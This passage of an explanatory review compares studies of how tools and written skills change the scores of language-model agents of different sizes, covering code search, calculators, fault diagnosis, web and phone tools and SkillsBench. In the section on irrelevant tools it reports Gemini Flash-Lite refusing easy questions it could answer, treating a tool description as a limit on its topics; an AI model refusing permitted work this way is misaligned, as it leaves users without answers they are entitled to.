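| Gain from the full tools | 7.7 points | 10.1 points | 2.6 points |

Overall, the tools substituted for model capability, although the ability to use them complemented it. The 32-billion-parameter model made much better use of the code it saw, but it usually found that code with grep, so the tools added little. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had much more to learn from the tools' output but seldom acted on it. Exposure in this experiment corresponds to headroom in the uplift identity, and conversion corresponds to the rescue rate.

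Multiplying the added exposure by the conversion rate gives a rough estimate of the combined effect: 2.1 points at 1.7 billion parameters (23.5 × 0.09), 5.6 at 4 billion and 2.1 at 32 billion. If the tools had added as much exposure for the 32-billion model as for the 1.7-billion model, its estimate would be 9.4 points (23.5 × 0.40). Like the real gains, the estimates peak at 4 billion parameters, but they are much too low for the two smaller models. One likely reason is that the real tools respond to the agent's own queries and print locations it can copy, while the inserted search results appear only once, before the agent makes any query.

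To check that the gain came from exposure to the right code, Bellam reran the full tools but replaced every output line that showed the right code with a random one. This removed 7.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 8.4 at 4 billion and 2.9 at 32 billion, which is most or all of what the tools had added.

The size of the difference in conversion depends on how one measures it. On tasks where a model's grep searches never revealed all the right code in any of the five runs, showing the code once raised scores by 7.7 points for the 1.7-billion model, 20.3 for the 4-billion model and 27.7 for the 32-billion model. The 4-billion model's gain was almost three quarters of the largest model's, whereas its conversion rate was 60% of the largest model's. Comparing gains understates the largest model's advantage, because it failed to find all the code on only 101 tasks, presumably the harder ones,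 while the 4-billion model failed on 210.

Small models do seem to take in the line that shows the answer. Bellam traced it with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which ones carry a given piece of information. In all three Qwen3 models, information about the inserted line reached the point where the model chooses a location. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model then favoured the right location over a decoy on only 72% of tasks, compared with 93% for the 4-billion model and 99.6% for the 32-billion model.

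If the largest model gained little because it searched well with grep, it should gain more where it searches badly. Bellam tested two of the models in a plainer harness, which had a single command-line tool in place of the separate tools for searching and reading. Adding the structural tools there raised the 4-billion model's score by 12.8 points, compared with 10.1 in the original harness, and the 32-billion model's by 10.2, compared with 2.6. The gap between their gains shrank from 7.5 points to 2.6, although the models, tasks and added tools were the same. In a recount of the logs, the 32-billion model found the right code on its own less than half as often in the command-line harness as in the original, which may explain the change.

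Exposure does not fully explain how much each model gained from the tools. With grep alone, the 14-billion model saw the right code in 69% of runs, slightly more often than the 32-billion model. The full tools raised exposure by a similar amount for both, but the 14-billion model gained almost three times as many points. According to Bellam's breakdown of the logs, this is partly because the 14-billion model, once it had the full tools, more often submitted the right code it had seen. However, the insertion experiment did not include the 14-billion model.

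### How far the coding result reaches

Bellam ran the study alone, and no other group has repeated it yet. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the gain would disappear or grow again in the much larger commercial models. Bellam planned the insertion experiment after seeing the main results, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered tests. The study also measures only whether agents find the code. In a small follow-up, a model that received the right files still fixed only 2 of 100 bugs, too few to show whether better searching leads to better repairs.

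Memorisation is a more specific worry. The study had a preset warning for any model that scored more than half as well from the bug report alone as with grep. The warning applied to the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, including all three in the main test of the size trend.

The warning may be a false alarm. Bellam collected 300 new tasks from after the models' release, and on these the 4-billion-parameter model scored 17.7% from the bug report alone and 18.7% with grep. Those scores would have triggered the same warning, even though the model could not have memorised the fixes. Apparently the bug report often reveals the bug's location. On the new tasks, the tools added 11.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 32-billion-parameter one, the same pattern as before.

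The Gemma models triggered no warning and showed a similar drop in gain, but the largest, Gemma 4 12B, is a poor test because it submitted no answer in 55% of its runs, which all scored zero. Doubling the number of turns hardly helped, because the model then often explored until it reached its text limit. It saw the right code in 86% of runs under every set of tools, so finding the code wasn't its main problem.

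### The tool-use tax

The coding agents all had some tools even in the baseline. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead started with a model that reasons in words without tools, and found that adding a calculator lowered its scores on school mathematics. They call the loss in performance from working through tool calls a "tool-use tax".

Their 500 problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each appeared in its original form and in four versions padded with distracting sentences, such as a remark about somebody else's sales. To find where the loss arose, the researchers moved from plain reasoning to working tools in three steps:

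1. The model switches from plain step-by-step reasoning to the format for function calls, but has no tool.
2. The model can call a calculator, but the calculator is a dummy that returns nothing useful.
3. The calculator works.

| Model | Plain reasoning | Call format, no tool | Dummy tool | Working tool | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | 84.8% | 30.6% | 52.1% | −33.4 points |
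| Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | 78.6% | 50.9% | 75.8% | −15.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 86.8% | 48.8% | 76.6% | −14.1 points |

For Qwen3-4B, the format lowered the score by 0.6 points, calling the dummy tool lowered it by another 54.2, and making the calculator work raised it by 21.4, for a net loss of 33.4 points. The net change was 17.7 points higher for the 32-billion model than for the 4-billion model, so the calculator is formally a complement here, but only because it harmed the stronger model less.

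On the original, unpadded problems, the calculator lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 39.8 points, Qwen3-32B's by 16.4 and GPT-4.1-mini's by 17.8. All three losses are larger than the averages that include the padded versions, so Zhang and colleagues' own figures don't support their explanation that distracting text exposes this weakness.

The instructions are a more plausible cause. The calculator prompt told the models to use the tool for all arithmetic and not to calculate mentally. It also asked for the final answer before the reasoning, whereas the plain-reasoning prompt asked for the reasoning first. Qwen3-4B averaged only 1.4 calculator calls per problem, and in 58% of its failures it made too few successful calculations to reach the answer.

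This casts doubt on the middle step. If a model obeys the instruction not to compute in its head and the calculator returns nothing useful, it has no permitted way to solve the problem. Some of the 54.2-point loss must therefore come from the useless output, which a user with a working calculator would never encounter. If that part is *d* points, the calling procedure itself causes a loss of 54.2 − *d*, and the calculator provides a gain of 21.4 − *d*. If *d* were 15, the loss would be 39.2 points and the gain 6.4. The net loss is the same for any value of *d*, because *d* is subtracted from both figures. The net figures are more reliable than the split between loss and gain, though they too compare two different prompts.

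Two further tests suggest that the procedure does matter. In one, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model entered. Qwen3-4B then reached 89.2% and Qwen3-32B 93.4%, but GPT-4.1-mini reached only 82.2%, less than with plain reasoning, so it evidently sometimes failed to report an answer it had been given. In the other, a small classifier predicted when the agent was about to stop too early and sent it back to the calculator. On a held-out half of the problems, this raised Qwen3-4B from 50.6% to 69.1%. Asking the model to reason in words before using the calculator again brought it to 74.9%, still well short of the 82.6% it reached by plain reasoning on the same problems. Qwen3-32B recovered less than a quarter of its loss.

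### Capability overlap

Zhang and colleagues say the calculator helped little because it mostly solved problems the models could already solve. To measure this, they take the problems that a model solves with the working tool but not with the dummy. The overlap ratio is the share of these problems that the model also solves by plain reasoning. They computed it for mathematics and for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For HotpotQA, the model could search and read the supplied sentences, compare values and calculate.

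| Task and model | Solved with the working tool only | Also solved by plain reasoning | Overlap ratio | Plain reasoning, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 673 | 603 | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-32B | 669 | 629 | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| Mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini | 780 | 744 | 95.4% | 90.7% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 332 | 292 | 88.0% | 74.8% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 58 | 39 | 67.2% | 84.2% |
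| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 57 | 32 | 56.1% | 87.1% |

(The first column counts problems solved with the working tool and failed with the dummy, and includes every padded version.)

The high overlap ratios for mathematics are weaker evidence against the calculator than they seem, because almost any tool would have high ratios. If the calculator's successes fell on problems at random, the overlap ratio would equal the accuracy of plain reasoning on all problems, shown in the last column. The actual ratios are only three to five points higher. The dummy tool probably inflates them too, since it makes a model fail many problems that the model would otherwise solve easily.

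The HotpotQA results for the two stronger models are more informative. Their overlap ratios are 17 and 31 points below their accuracy with plain reasoning, so the tools helped disproportionately on questions that the models could not answer alone. However, each ratio is based on fewer than 60 cases, and tools had a small net effect on HotpotQA for every model, a loss of 0.6 to 2.5 points.

### Image agents that call tools on problems they can already solve

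Overlap is also high in agents trained to use tools. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop a picture or make a calculation. The paper compared each agent with the same agent told not to use code, and with a separate model trained on similar material without tool calls.

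At least one of the two alternatives without tools also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. Some overlap is likely by chance alone, because a problem counts if either alternative solves it. Guo and colleagues classified about 28,000 runs in which DeepEyesV2 called a tool but only about 800 in which Thyme did. Thyme therefore seems to have used its tools rarely, and most of its successes probably involved no tool call.

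The cases in which the agents did call a tool are more telling. This is how they compare with the same agent's results when it could not use tools:

| Outcome when the agent called a tool | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

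Rescues and harms almost exactly cancel for both agents, though some of both will be chance differences between runs. DeepEyesV2 would have failed 38% of these problems without tools, so the tools had room to help, but it still failed about three quarters of those problems after calling a tool.

In one test, Guo and colleagues kept DeepEyesV2's tool calls but replaced each result with an empty placeholder before the agent gave its final answer. Across 15 benchmarks, no score fell by more than 4.2 points, and most changed by less than two. An empty result therefore need not lower scores much when the agent can still use the image and its own reasoning. The comparison with the dummy calculator is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it fits the view that the dummy calculator lowered performance so much because mental arithmetic was banned.

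### Tools that stop models from answering

*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm that a tool can do merely by being available. Six models received 500 easy questions, such as which city is the capital of Australia, once with no tool and once with a tool from the same field that could not answer the question, such as a database of current populations. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool, but only 63.5% correctly with the irrelevant tool available.

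| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Flash-Lite seldom called the tool but often declined to answer. For example, when asked about an instrument for measuring wind, it replied that it could only provide weather information, although it had named the instrument correctly without the tool. It seems to have treated the tool's description as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. Performance suffered most when the tool could almost answer the question. The median model solved 37% of the indefinite integrals when given a tool for definite integrals, but still answered 85% of the basic chemistry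 questions when given a tool for looking up chemical properties.

Across developers, the loss does not follow model size or general ability. GPT-OSS, with 20 billion parameters, lost almost nothing, while Llama, with 70 billion, lost more than half its correct answers. Within the Gemini family, the stronger models lost less, but even Pro lost about a third. The models could answer nearly all the questions unaided, so there were almost no wrong answers to rescue, and the losses come close to measuring the harm rate directly. Each question ran only once per condition, and a Gemini model graded the answers, but neither weakness could plausibly explain drops of this size.

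A short instruction recovered much of the loss. When Paturi and colleagues told the models that the tools were optional and did not limit which questions they could answer, Flash-Lite rose from 23.4% to 64.4% and Llama from 38.0% to 83.6%. But the instruction also reduced how often GPT-OSS called the tool on questions that needed it, from 94.4% of cases to 72.4%.

Other models call tools too readily. In Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 tasks that were easy enough to solve directly, and Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482. Yet a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal states, before the model wrote anything, whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task that the model would fail and one that it would solve, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B and between 93% and 96% for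 the five larger models. The researchers then used its prediction to start each reply with a sentence stating whether to use a tool, which cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

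## Ready-made tools: when weak models gain and strong models lose

In most studies of tools, researchers give several models a finished set of tools and record which models improve, without breaking down the effect in this way. Their results are closer to what a buyer would see. In several such studies from 2025 and 2026, weak models gain a good deal while the strongest gain nothing or lose a little. Exceptions to this pattern help to show what causes it.

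### Fault diagnosis with and without specialised tools

Large online services often consist of many small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. When one fails, others slow down too, so an engineer has to use measurements such as processor load and response time to work out where the trouble began. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (October 2026) gave agents this task for 375 failures in three test systems with 12, 15 and 64 services. Every failure came from one of five kinds of fault in a single service, and the agent had to name the service and the kind of fault.

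The researchers built 24 specialised tools at three levels. Six tools fetch measurements. Twelve analyse them, for example by finding unusual values or the moment when a value changed. Six produce a diagnosis, such as a ranked list of suspect services. In the comparison condition, the agent had none of these tools but could write and run its own analysis of the same data through a general Python interface. The table gives the share of cases in which each of four Qwen models put the right service first:

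| Model | Python interface | Data tools only | Data and analysis tools | All three levels | Change from Python to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 45.7% | +30.9 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6% | 45.2% | 49.9% | 54.0% | +14.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 45.0% | 63.9% | 69.2% | +33.6 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4% | 52.7% | 64.0% | 78.0% | −7.4 points |

The full toolset helped the three weaker models but lowered the score of the strongest, Qwen3.7-Plus, by 7.4 points, or about 28 of the 375 cases. Qwen3.7-Plus had little room to improve, which limits its possible gain but can't explain a loss. Part of the smallest model's gain came from returning a valid diagnosis more often. It failed to return one in 22% of cases with Python and 2% with the full toolset. When it did return one, it was right about 19% of the time with Python and 47% with the full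 toolset, so most of the gain remains when those failures are excluded.

Python is a powerful tool for a model that programs well. When the data tools replaced it, Qwen3.7-Plus dropped from 85.4% to 52.7%, while the three weaker models improved by 5.6 to 14.5 points. The strong model's own analysis code was better than the ready-made analysis, so its lower score with the full toolset doesn't mean that it works best without tools.

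The result reverses when the data tools are the baseline. The full toolset then adds 16.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Qwen3.7-Plus, a difference of 8.9 points in favor of the stronger model. With Python as the baseline, the toolset's effect is 38.3 points lower for Qwen3.7-Plus than for Qwen3-8B. The same toolset therefore substitutes for ability when compared with Python and complements it when compared with the data tools.

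For the strongest model, Qwen3.7-Plus, the choice of tools also affects speed and token use. With just the six diagnosis tools, it scored 82.8%, nearly as much as with Python, but took 36 seconds per case instead of 89 and used less than half as many tokens.

### Delegating, calling and overriding

An agent benefits from a tool that returns a diagnosis only if it delegates the work to the tool, calls it properly and keeps the result when it is right. The models failed at different steps.

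With all 24 tools available, Qwen3-8B called a diagnosis tool in only 0.8% of its runs, yet adding those tools lowered its score from 59.6% to 45.7%. With so few calls, bad advice from the tools can't explain the drop. The longer list of tools apparently disrupted the model's own search, since its runs became longer and contained more malformed calls. Paturi and colleagues saw a similar effect when the mere presence of an irrelevant tool stopped models from answering easy questions.

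Qwen3-235B used the diagnosis tools in 91.5% of its runs but often called them badly. Only about half of its runs produced a ranking of suspects. In about a third of its calls to the tool that combines evidence, it narrowed the time window the tool examined, which cut the accuracy of the top suspect from 83% to 53%.

Qwen3-32B obtained rankings as accurate as those of Qwen3.7-Plus, then overrode nearly a third of the correct ones with an answer of its own.

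Qwen3.7-Plus delegated in 94% of its runs, and most of its losses also came from overriding. With only the diagnosis tools, it abandoned a correct top suspect in 4.2% of runs and corrected a wrong one in 2.7%. Adding the analysis tools raised these rates to 9.3% and 3.8%. It would have scored higher by always accepting the top suspect. In one case, a diagnosis tool correctly identified the login service as the cause of a delay, but an analysis tool ranked a memory reading from the payment service as the most unusual signal. The model treated the login delay as a symptom of a problem elsewhere and chose the payment service as the cause.

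Overriding did not always do harm. When the model switched to the service that the analysis tools ranked as most unusual, the switch was right 79% of the time in the 12-service system, but only 5% of the time in the other two systems. A strong model's loss therefore depends on both its judgement and how misleading the extra evidence is.

### Every model gained at naming the kind of fault

The full toolset helped all four models with the second half of the task, where random guessing would score 20%:

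| Model | Python interface | Data tools only | Data and analysis tools | All three levels | Change from Python to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.5% | 24.4% | 28.7% | 25.7% | +8.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.4% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 31.1% | +6.7 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.5% | 24.3% | 39.3% | 41.2% | +17.7 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 41.4% | 24.3% | 47.3% | 49.0% | +7.6 points |

Here, the strongest model's own analysis tended to name a fault after its most visible symptom, although almost any kind of fault can raise processor load somewhere. With Python, the model recognised 28.9% of memory faults and no disk faults. With the full toolset, it recognised 77.8% of memory faults and 29.8% of disk faults, but its success on delay faults fell from 84.4% to 50.2%. It almost never recognised packet loss in either condition.

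This table also changes how to interpret the earlier result that stronger models gain more from the analysis tools at this task, because those gains are measured from the data tools alone. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 17.1 points lower with the data tools alone than with Python, so only 5.9 points of its 23.0-point gain are an improvement on its score with Python. Measured from Python, the data and analysis tools together added 11.2, 3.9, 15.8 and 5.9 points, in the order of the table, with no trend.

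All four models come from one developer, and the strongest also belongs to a newer generation than the others, so its advantage may not come from size. The faults were artificial and came from a single benchmark. Testing whether the pattern extends further requires evidence from other kinds of work.

### Website tools written by models and by people

An agent normally operates a website by clicking and typing. A tool can replace a series of these steps with one call, such as a search with the right filters already set. Lou and colleagues tested five models with three sets of these tools on WebArena and on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks also involve images.

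Models wrote two of the sets. *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had an agent try out each site's existing functions, such as search and sorting, and turn each one into a tool. An agent tested every tool and repaired those that failed, which left about eight per WebArena site. The paper doesn't name the model that wrote them, but the software's default setting suggests it was GPT-5-mini. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o invent and practise tasks on each site for 160 rounds, then saved successful runs as Python functions, about 88 per site. The third set was the documented programming interfaces that human developers had built for the sites, about 437 per site.

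In the table of uplifts, the figure before the slash is for WebArena and the one after it for VisualWebArena:

| Model | Tools by GPT-5-mini | Tools by GPT-4o | Human-built interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | +4.2 / +7.1 | +2.1 / +2.0 | +12.4 / +5.5 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | +4.9 / +2.5 | −0.7 / −1.7 | +14.6 / +5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.2 / +1.6 | +1.3 / −1.6 | +19.6 / +8.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.1 / +0.8 | −2.4 / −3.6 | +16.5 / +4.0 |
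| GPT-5 | −2.0 / −0.9 | −1.8 / −3.5 | +13.4 / +3.4 |

Lou and colleagues conclude that model-written tools help reliably only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the model that wrote them. They call this one-way distillation, because ability passes from a stronger model to a weaker one but not the other way. GPT-5-nano, the weakest model, gained from both model-written sets on both benchmarks. All three models that scored below GPT-5-mini without tools gained from the tools attributed to GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o had scored 22.6% on WebArena, and only GPT-5-nano was clearly below that.

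The losses among stronger models were small, and chance could explain most of them individually. GPT-4o's tools give the more convincing evidence of harm, since they lowered seven of the four stronger models' eight scores. Many of these tools were also too specific to be of much use, such as one that searched for a product and marked it as on sale in a single step. The agents never called a large share of the set.

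The human-built interfaces raised all ten scores. On WebArena, with the models in order of their scores without tools, the gains were 12.4, 14.6, 19.6, 16.5 and 13.4 points. The uplift identity allows this rise and fall. Gains peaked at GPT-5-mini on both WebArena and VisualWebArena. Shrinking headroom accounts for somewhat more than half of the fall from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 on WebArena. The rest comes from a drop in normalized gain from 24% to 21%, which is small enough to be chance.

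These large gains partly reflect a weak baseline. The harness used to test the human-built interfaces gave agents long, repetitive text descriptions of each page and no screenshots. Even with the interfaces, all five models scored lower on WebArena in that harness than they did in Prabhu and colleagues' harness with no added tools. GPT-5, for example, scored 49.9% with the interfaces and 52.9% with only ordinary browsing in the better harness. When Lou and colleagues added screenshots to the first harness, the interfaces' uplift for GPT-5 fell from 10.9 to 6.0 points on a shop-management site and from 18.8 to 16.0 points on a discussion forum. The interfaces still helped, but part of their original benefit came from compensating for the missing screenshots.

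### Changing the author of the tools

The three toolsets differ in more than who wrote them, so the comparison can't establish that the author's ability matters. Lou and colleagues therefore ran the two tool-writing methods again with different models as authors. The table shows the change in score on one website for each method:

| Website and author | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
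| Shop management, tools by GPT-4o | +2.2 | +3.3 | −0.5 |
| Shop management, tools by GPT-5-mini | +6.6 | +4.4 | −1.6 |
| Shop management, tools by GPT-5 | +7.7 | +6.0 | +1.1 |
| Forum, tools by GPT-4o | +7.1 | −7.0 | −9.7 |
| Forum, tools by GPT-5-mini | +9.7 | −5.3 | −7.9 |
| Forum, tools by GPT-5 | +12.3 | +4.4 | +0.8 |

GPT-5's tools were the best for all three models on both sites. When the tools came from the same model, weaker users nearly always gained more, and GPT-5 gained about a point from its own tools. These results support the distillation account, with some reservations. To save money, Lou and colleagues tested only the two sites where the trend had been clearest, which probably makes it look stronger than it is. The forum also has only 106 tasks, so a change of five points is about five tasks. And on the shop site, GPT-5-mini gained even from its own tools and from those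 of GPT-4o, a weaker browser.

### Two earlier papers with opposite conclusions

The two model-written toolsets come from papers that Lou and colleagues found to conflict over which models benefit more. Part of that conflict depends on how gains are measured. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the tools GPT-4o wrote raised its own WebArena score from 22.6% to 29.8% and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.2% to 14.1%. Relative to its original score, the weaker model gained more, about 53% against 32%. But the stronger model gained more in percentage points, 7.2 against 4.9, and its normalized gain was also larger, at 9% against 5%. On either of those two scales, the tools complemented ability, contrary to the paper's conclusion that weaker models benefit more. Zheng and colleagues themselves observed that models often picked the wrong function or filled in the wrong values, and that GPT-4o-mini had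 more trouble with this than GPT-4o.

The two teams also tested different packages of aids. Prabhu and colleagues paired a GPT-5 planner with a GPT-5-mini model that carried out the steps, and they gave the agent a page reader and a separate checker along with the website tools. Lou and colleagues used one model for both planning and acting. These differences may explain the opposite trend that Lou and colleagues attribute to Prabhu and colleagues, so the two papers need not contradict each other about the value of website tools.

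### Tools for operating a phone

A third study found that only one of four models gained much from added tools. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, had coding agents operate an Android phone by typing commands, without seeing the screen. The agents could always use the ordinary command line. In one condition, they also had four tools for querying a database, reading a file, writing a file and finding files. Each configuration attempted the 116 tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark three times.

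| Harness | Model | Command line only | With the four tools | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.8% | 71.8% | 0.0 points |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.5% | 66.1% | −1.4 points |
| mini-swe-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.5% | 70.7% | 1.2 points |
| mini-swe-agent | MiniMax M2.7 | 57.2% | 58.3% | 1.1 points |
| mini-swe-agent | GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.7% | 61.5% | 11.8 points |
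| Terminus-2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 59.8% | 0.9 points |
| Terminus-2 | MiniMax M2.7 | 55.2% | 55.2% | 0.0 points |
| Terminus-2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 63.2% | 14.3 points |

GPT-5.3 Codex had the lowest scores without the tools and was the only model to gain substantially. The tools also cut its running costs by 23% in one harness and 28% in the other. Gu and colleagues infer that developers should decide whether to provide such tools based on the model's strength.

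Codex seems to have been a fairly capable model with one particular weakness, which the tools fixed. General strength does not explain the result, because MiniMax M2.7 was only six to eight points ahead of Codex without the tools, yet it gained almost nothing from them. With the tools, Codex overtook it in both harnesses. On MobileWorld, a harder phone benchmark, Codex scored 36.2% and MiniMax 16.8% in the same harness, both with tools.

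That weakness was probably in punctuating commands. An instruction to the phone passes through more than one program that treats quotation marks as part of the command, so an apostrophe in the text of a note can break the command. The four tools encode the text so that it arrives intact. Gu and colleagues describe this as one of the reasons for the gain and illustrate it with two pairs of Codex runs, but they don't report how much of the gain it explains. Their failure counts fit this explanation loosely, since the share of Codex's failed runs in which it gave up too early fell from 26% to 12% with the tools.

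### Whether the tool holds something the model lacks

All three bodies of evidence make sense if a tool helps when it provides something the model can't reliably produce itself. Qwen3.7-Plus could write a better search for the faulty service than the ready-made one, but its own analysis never identified a disk fault. GPT-5 could already browse as well as GPT-4o's tools, but being good at clicking doesn't give an agent direct access to a site's data. Codex, apparently unlike the other models, had trouble with quotation marks. Stronger models lack fewer things, so ready-made tools will often look like substitutes for ability, but what a model lacks depends on the task.

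If this is right, tools that add no new abilities should leave scores about the same. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents in *The Devil Is in the Interface*. They took an agent that had only the command line and offered the same abilities in other forms, such as separate commands for searching, viewing and editing files. Three models attempted 65 bug fixes ten times in each of six arrangements, and each model's overall success rate was similar in all of them.

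The separate commands did make the models more consistent. Xu and colleagues measured the chance that several attempts at the same task all succeed. For nine attempts, this chance rose from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest model. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained between 1.3 and 3.1 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts.

An agent can become more consistent while its average success rate stays the same. Suppose an agent solves each of two tasks half the time. The chance that it succeeds in all five attempts at a task is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If it instead solves one task 90% of the time and the other 10%, its average is still 50%, but the chance of five successes, averaged over the two tasks, is about 30%. Xu and colleagues suggest that clearer commands help weaker models avoid small mistakes that add up over a long task. Repackaging can therefore improve reliability,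 which a weak model may also lack.

Several results don't fit the simple version of this account. For example, Qwen3-8B did worse at finding the faulty service when it had more tools, even though the added tools produced correct rankings for other models. Qwen3-8B did not call the added tools, and it had a longer list to choose from.

GPT-4o is harder to explain, because it gained 7.2 points from tools that came mostly from its own practice. The explanation still holds if "can't produce" means "can't produce in the time available". GPT-4o had 160 rounds to explore each website beforehand but only ten steps for each test task, so the tools stored work that it could not have repeated during the test. However, with the same tools on the same benchmark, GPT-5-mini gained only 1.3 points and Mistral Large 3.1 lost 0.7, though both scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o without tools. Perhaps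 the tools suited the way GPT-4o works because they came mostly from its own practice, but nobody has tested this. The same doubt applies to skills that models write for themselves.

The form of the help also matters. Lou and colleagues translated GPT-4o's functions into written instructions, so that the agent could read the steps rather than run them as a block. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the functions or with no help, but GPT-5-nano did not benefit in this way. The content was nearly the same, but only the stronger model could pick out the useful parts of a procedure and ignore the rest.

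Python is the clearest example that a model doesn't always benefit from a tool that supplies an ability it lacks. None of the Qwen models can run code without it, yet only the strongest used it to produce good diagnoses. A general tool like Python leaves most of the work to the model, so stronger models tend to benefit more. When a specialised tool has already done the work, the model needs to do little more than call it correctly and recognise that it should accept the answer. Weak models can therefore gain a lot from such a tool, while a strong model gains only if the tool's work is better than its own.

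## Written skills tested across many commercial models

A written skill, like Python, leaves most of the work to the model, which suggests that stronger models should gain more from it. But a skill consists of know-how that a stronger model is more likely to have already. In 2026, several teams gave the same skills to many commercial models to find out which effect is larger. SkillsBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, measures success more reliably than most of these studies because it uses test scripts rather than another language model to score agents.

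### How SkillsBench works

Each of the 87 tasks has a written instruction, a sealed computing environment with the data, a reference solution and an automatic checker. An agent passes only if its output passes every test the checker runs. The reference solution must pass too, which proves that the task is possible. Contributors from universities and companies proposed 400 tasks, of which Li and colleagues accepted 87 in eight fields. They estimate that 81 would take a human specialist at least an hour.

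The skills for a task sit in a folder inside its environment. The agent sees a short description of each skill and decides whether to open it, since the instruction never mentions the skills. An automatic check and human reviewers rejected skills that contained file names, numbers or commands specific to the task. In one task, the agent has to analyse hedge funds' holdings from their filings with the US securities regulator. The skill explains where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare quarters. No model solved this task without the skill, but 68.5% of runs succeeded with it.

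Eighteen pairs of model and harness attempted every task three times with skills and three times without. Skills raised the average success rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 pairs improved. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering. Headroom can't explain this difference, because the success rate without skills was already higher in natural science (42.0%) than in software engineering (37.6%). Li and colleagues suggest that training covers software well and specialised scientific procedures poorly, which fits the idea that an aid helps when it provides something the model lacks.

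These results come from skills that were better than average. Li and colleagues gave the skills in the benchmark an average rating of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for those in circulation. They also didn't test a placebo, such as irrelevant text of the same length. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the skills fit the tasks too closely. One task is to find flood days at river gauges, and three skills supply the data service to call, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Together these are nearly a complete solution, so SkillsBench may partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

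### Uplift by base score

The table groups the 18 pairs by their success rate without skills. Li and colleagues don't report this grouping or the averages, which are new calculations from the published scores.

| Base score | Pairs | Average uplift | Smallest uplift | Largest uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 3 | 13.2 points | 4.1 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) | 18.8 (Grok 4.3) |
| 25% to 35% | 8 | 19.3 points | 11.5 (GPT-5.4 Mini) | 25.7 (GLM 5.1) |
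| Above 35% | 7 | 15.0 points | 7.1 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 24.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI) |

The averages rise and then fall, as the uplift identity allows, but this is weak evidence that the middle of the range gains most. Gains vary much more within each group than between groups. In the top group, GPT-5.5 in OpenHands gained 15.8 points from a base score of 51.5%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 7.1 from 41.1%, although it had more room to improve. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the bottom group's low average would rise to 17.8 points. Each individual score also has a margin of error of about four to six points.

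The harness also affects the result. Three models ran both in OpenHands and in their developer's own harness, and all three gained more in the developer's. The gap was seven points for Claude Opus 4.7, 5.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.9 for GPT-5.5. All three developer-harness runs fall in the top group and raise its average. If only OpenHands runs are counted, the three groups average 13.2, 19.3 and 10.6 points, which makes the peak in the middle group much clearer. But the top group then has only four models, two of which are versions of Claude Opus, so its low average may reflect Claude's results in OpenHands more than a pattern among strong models.

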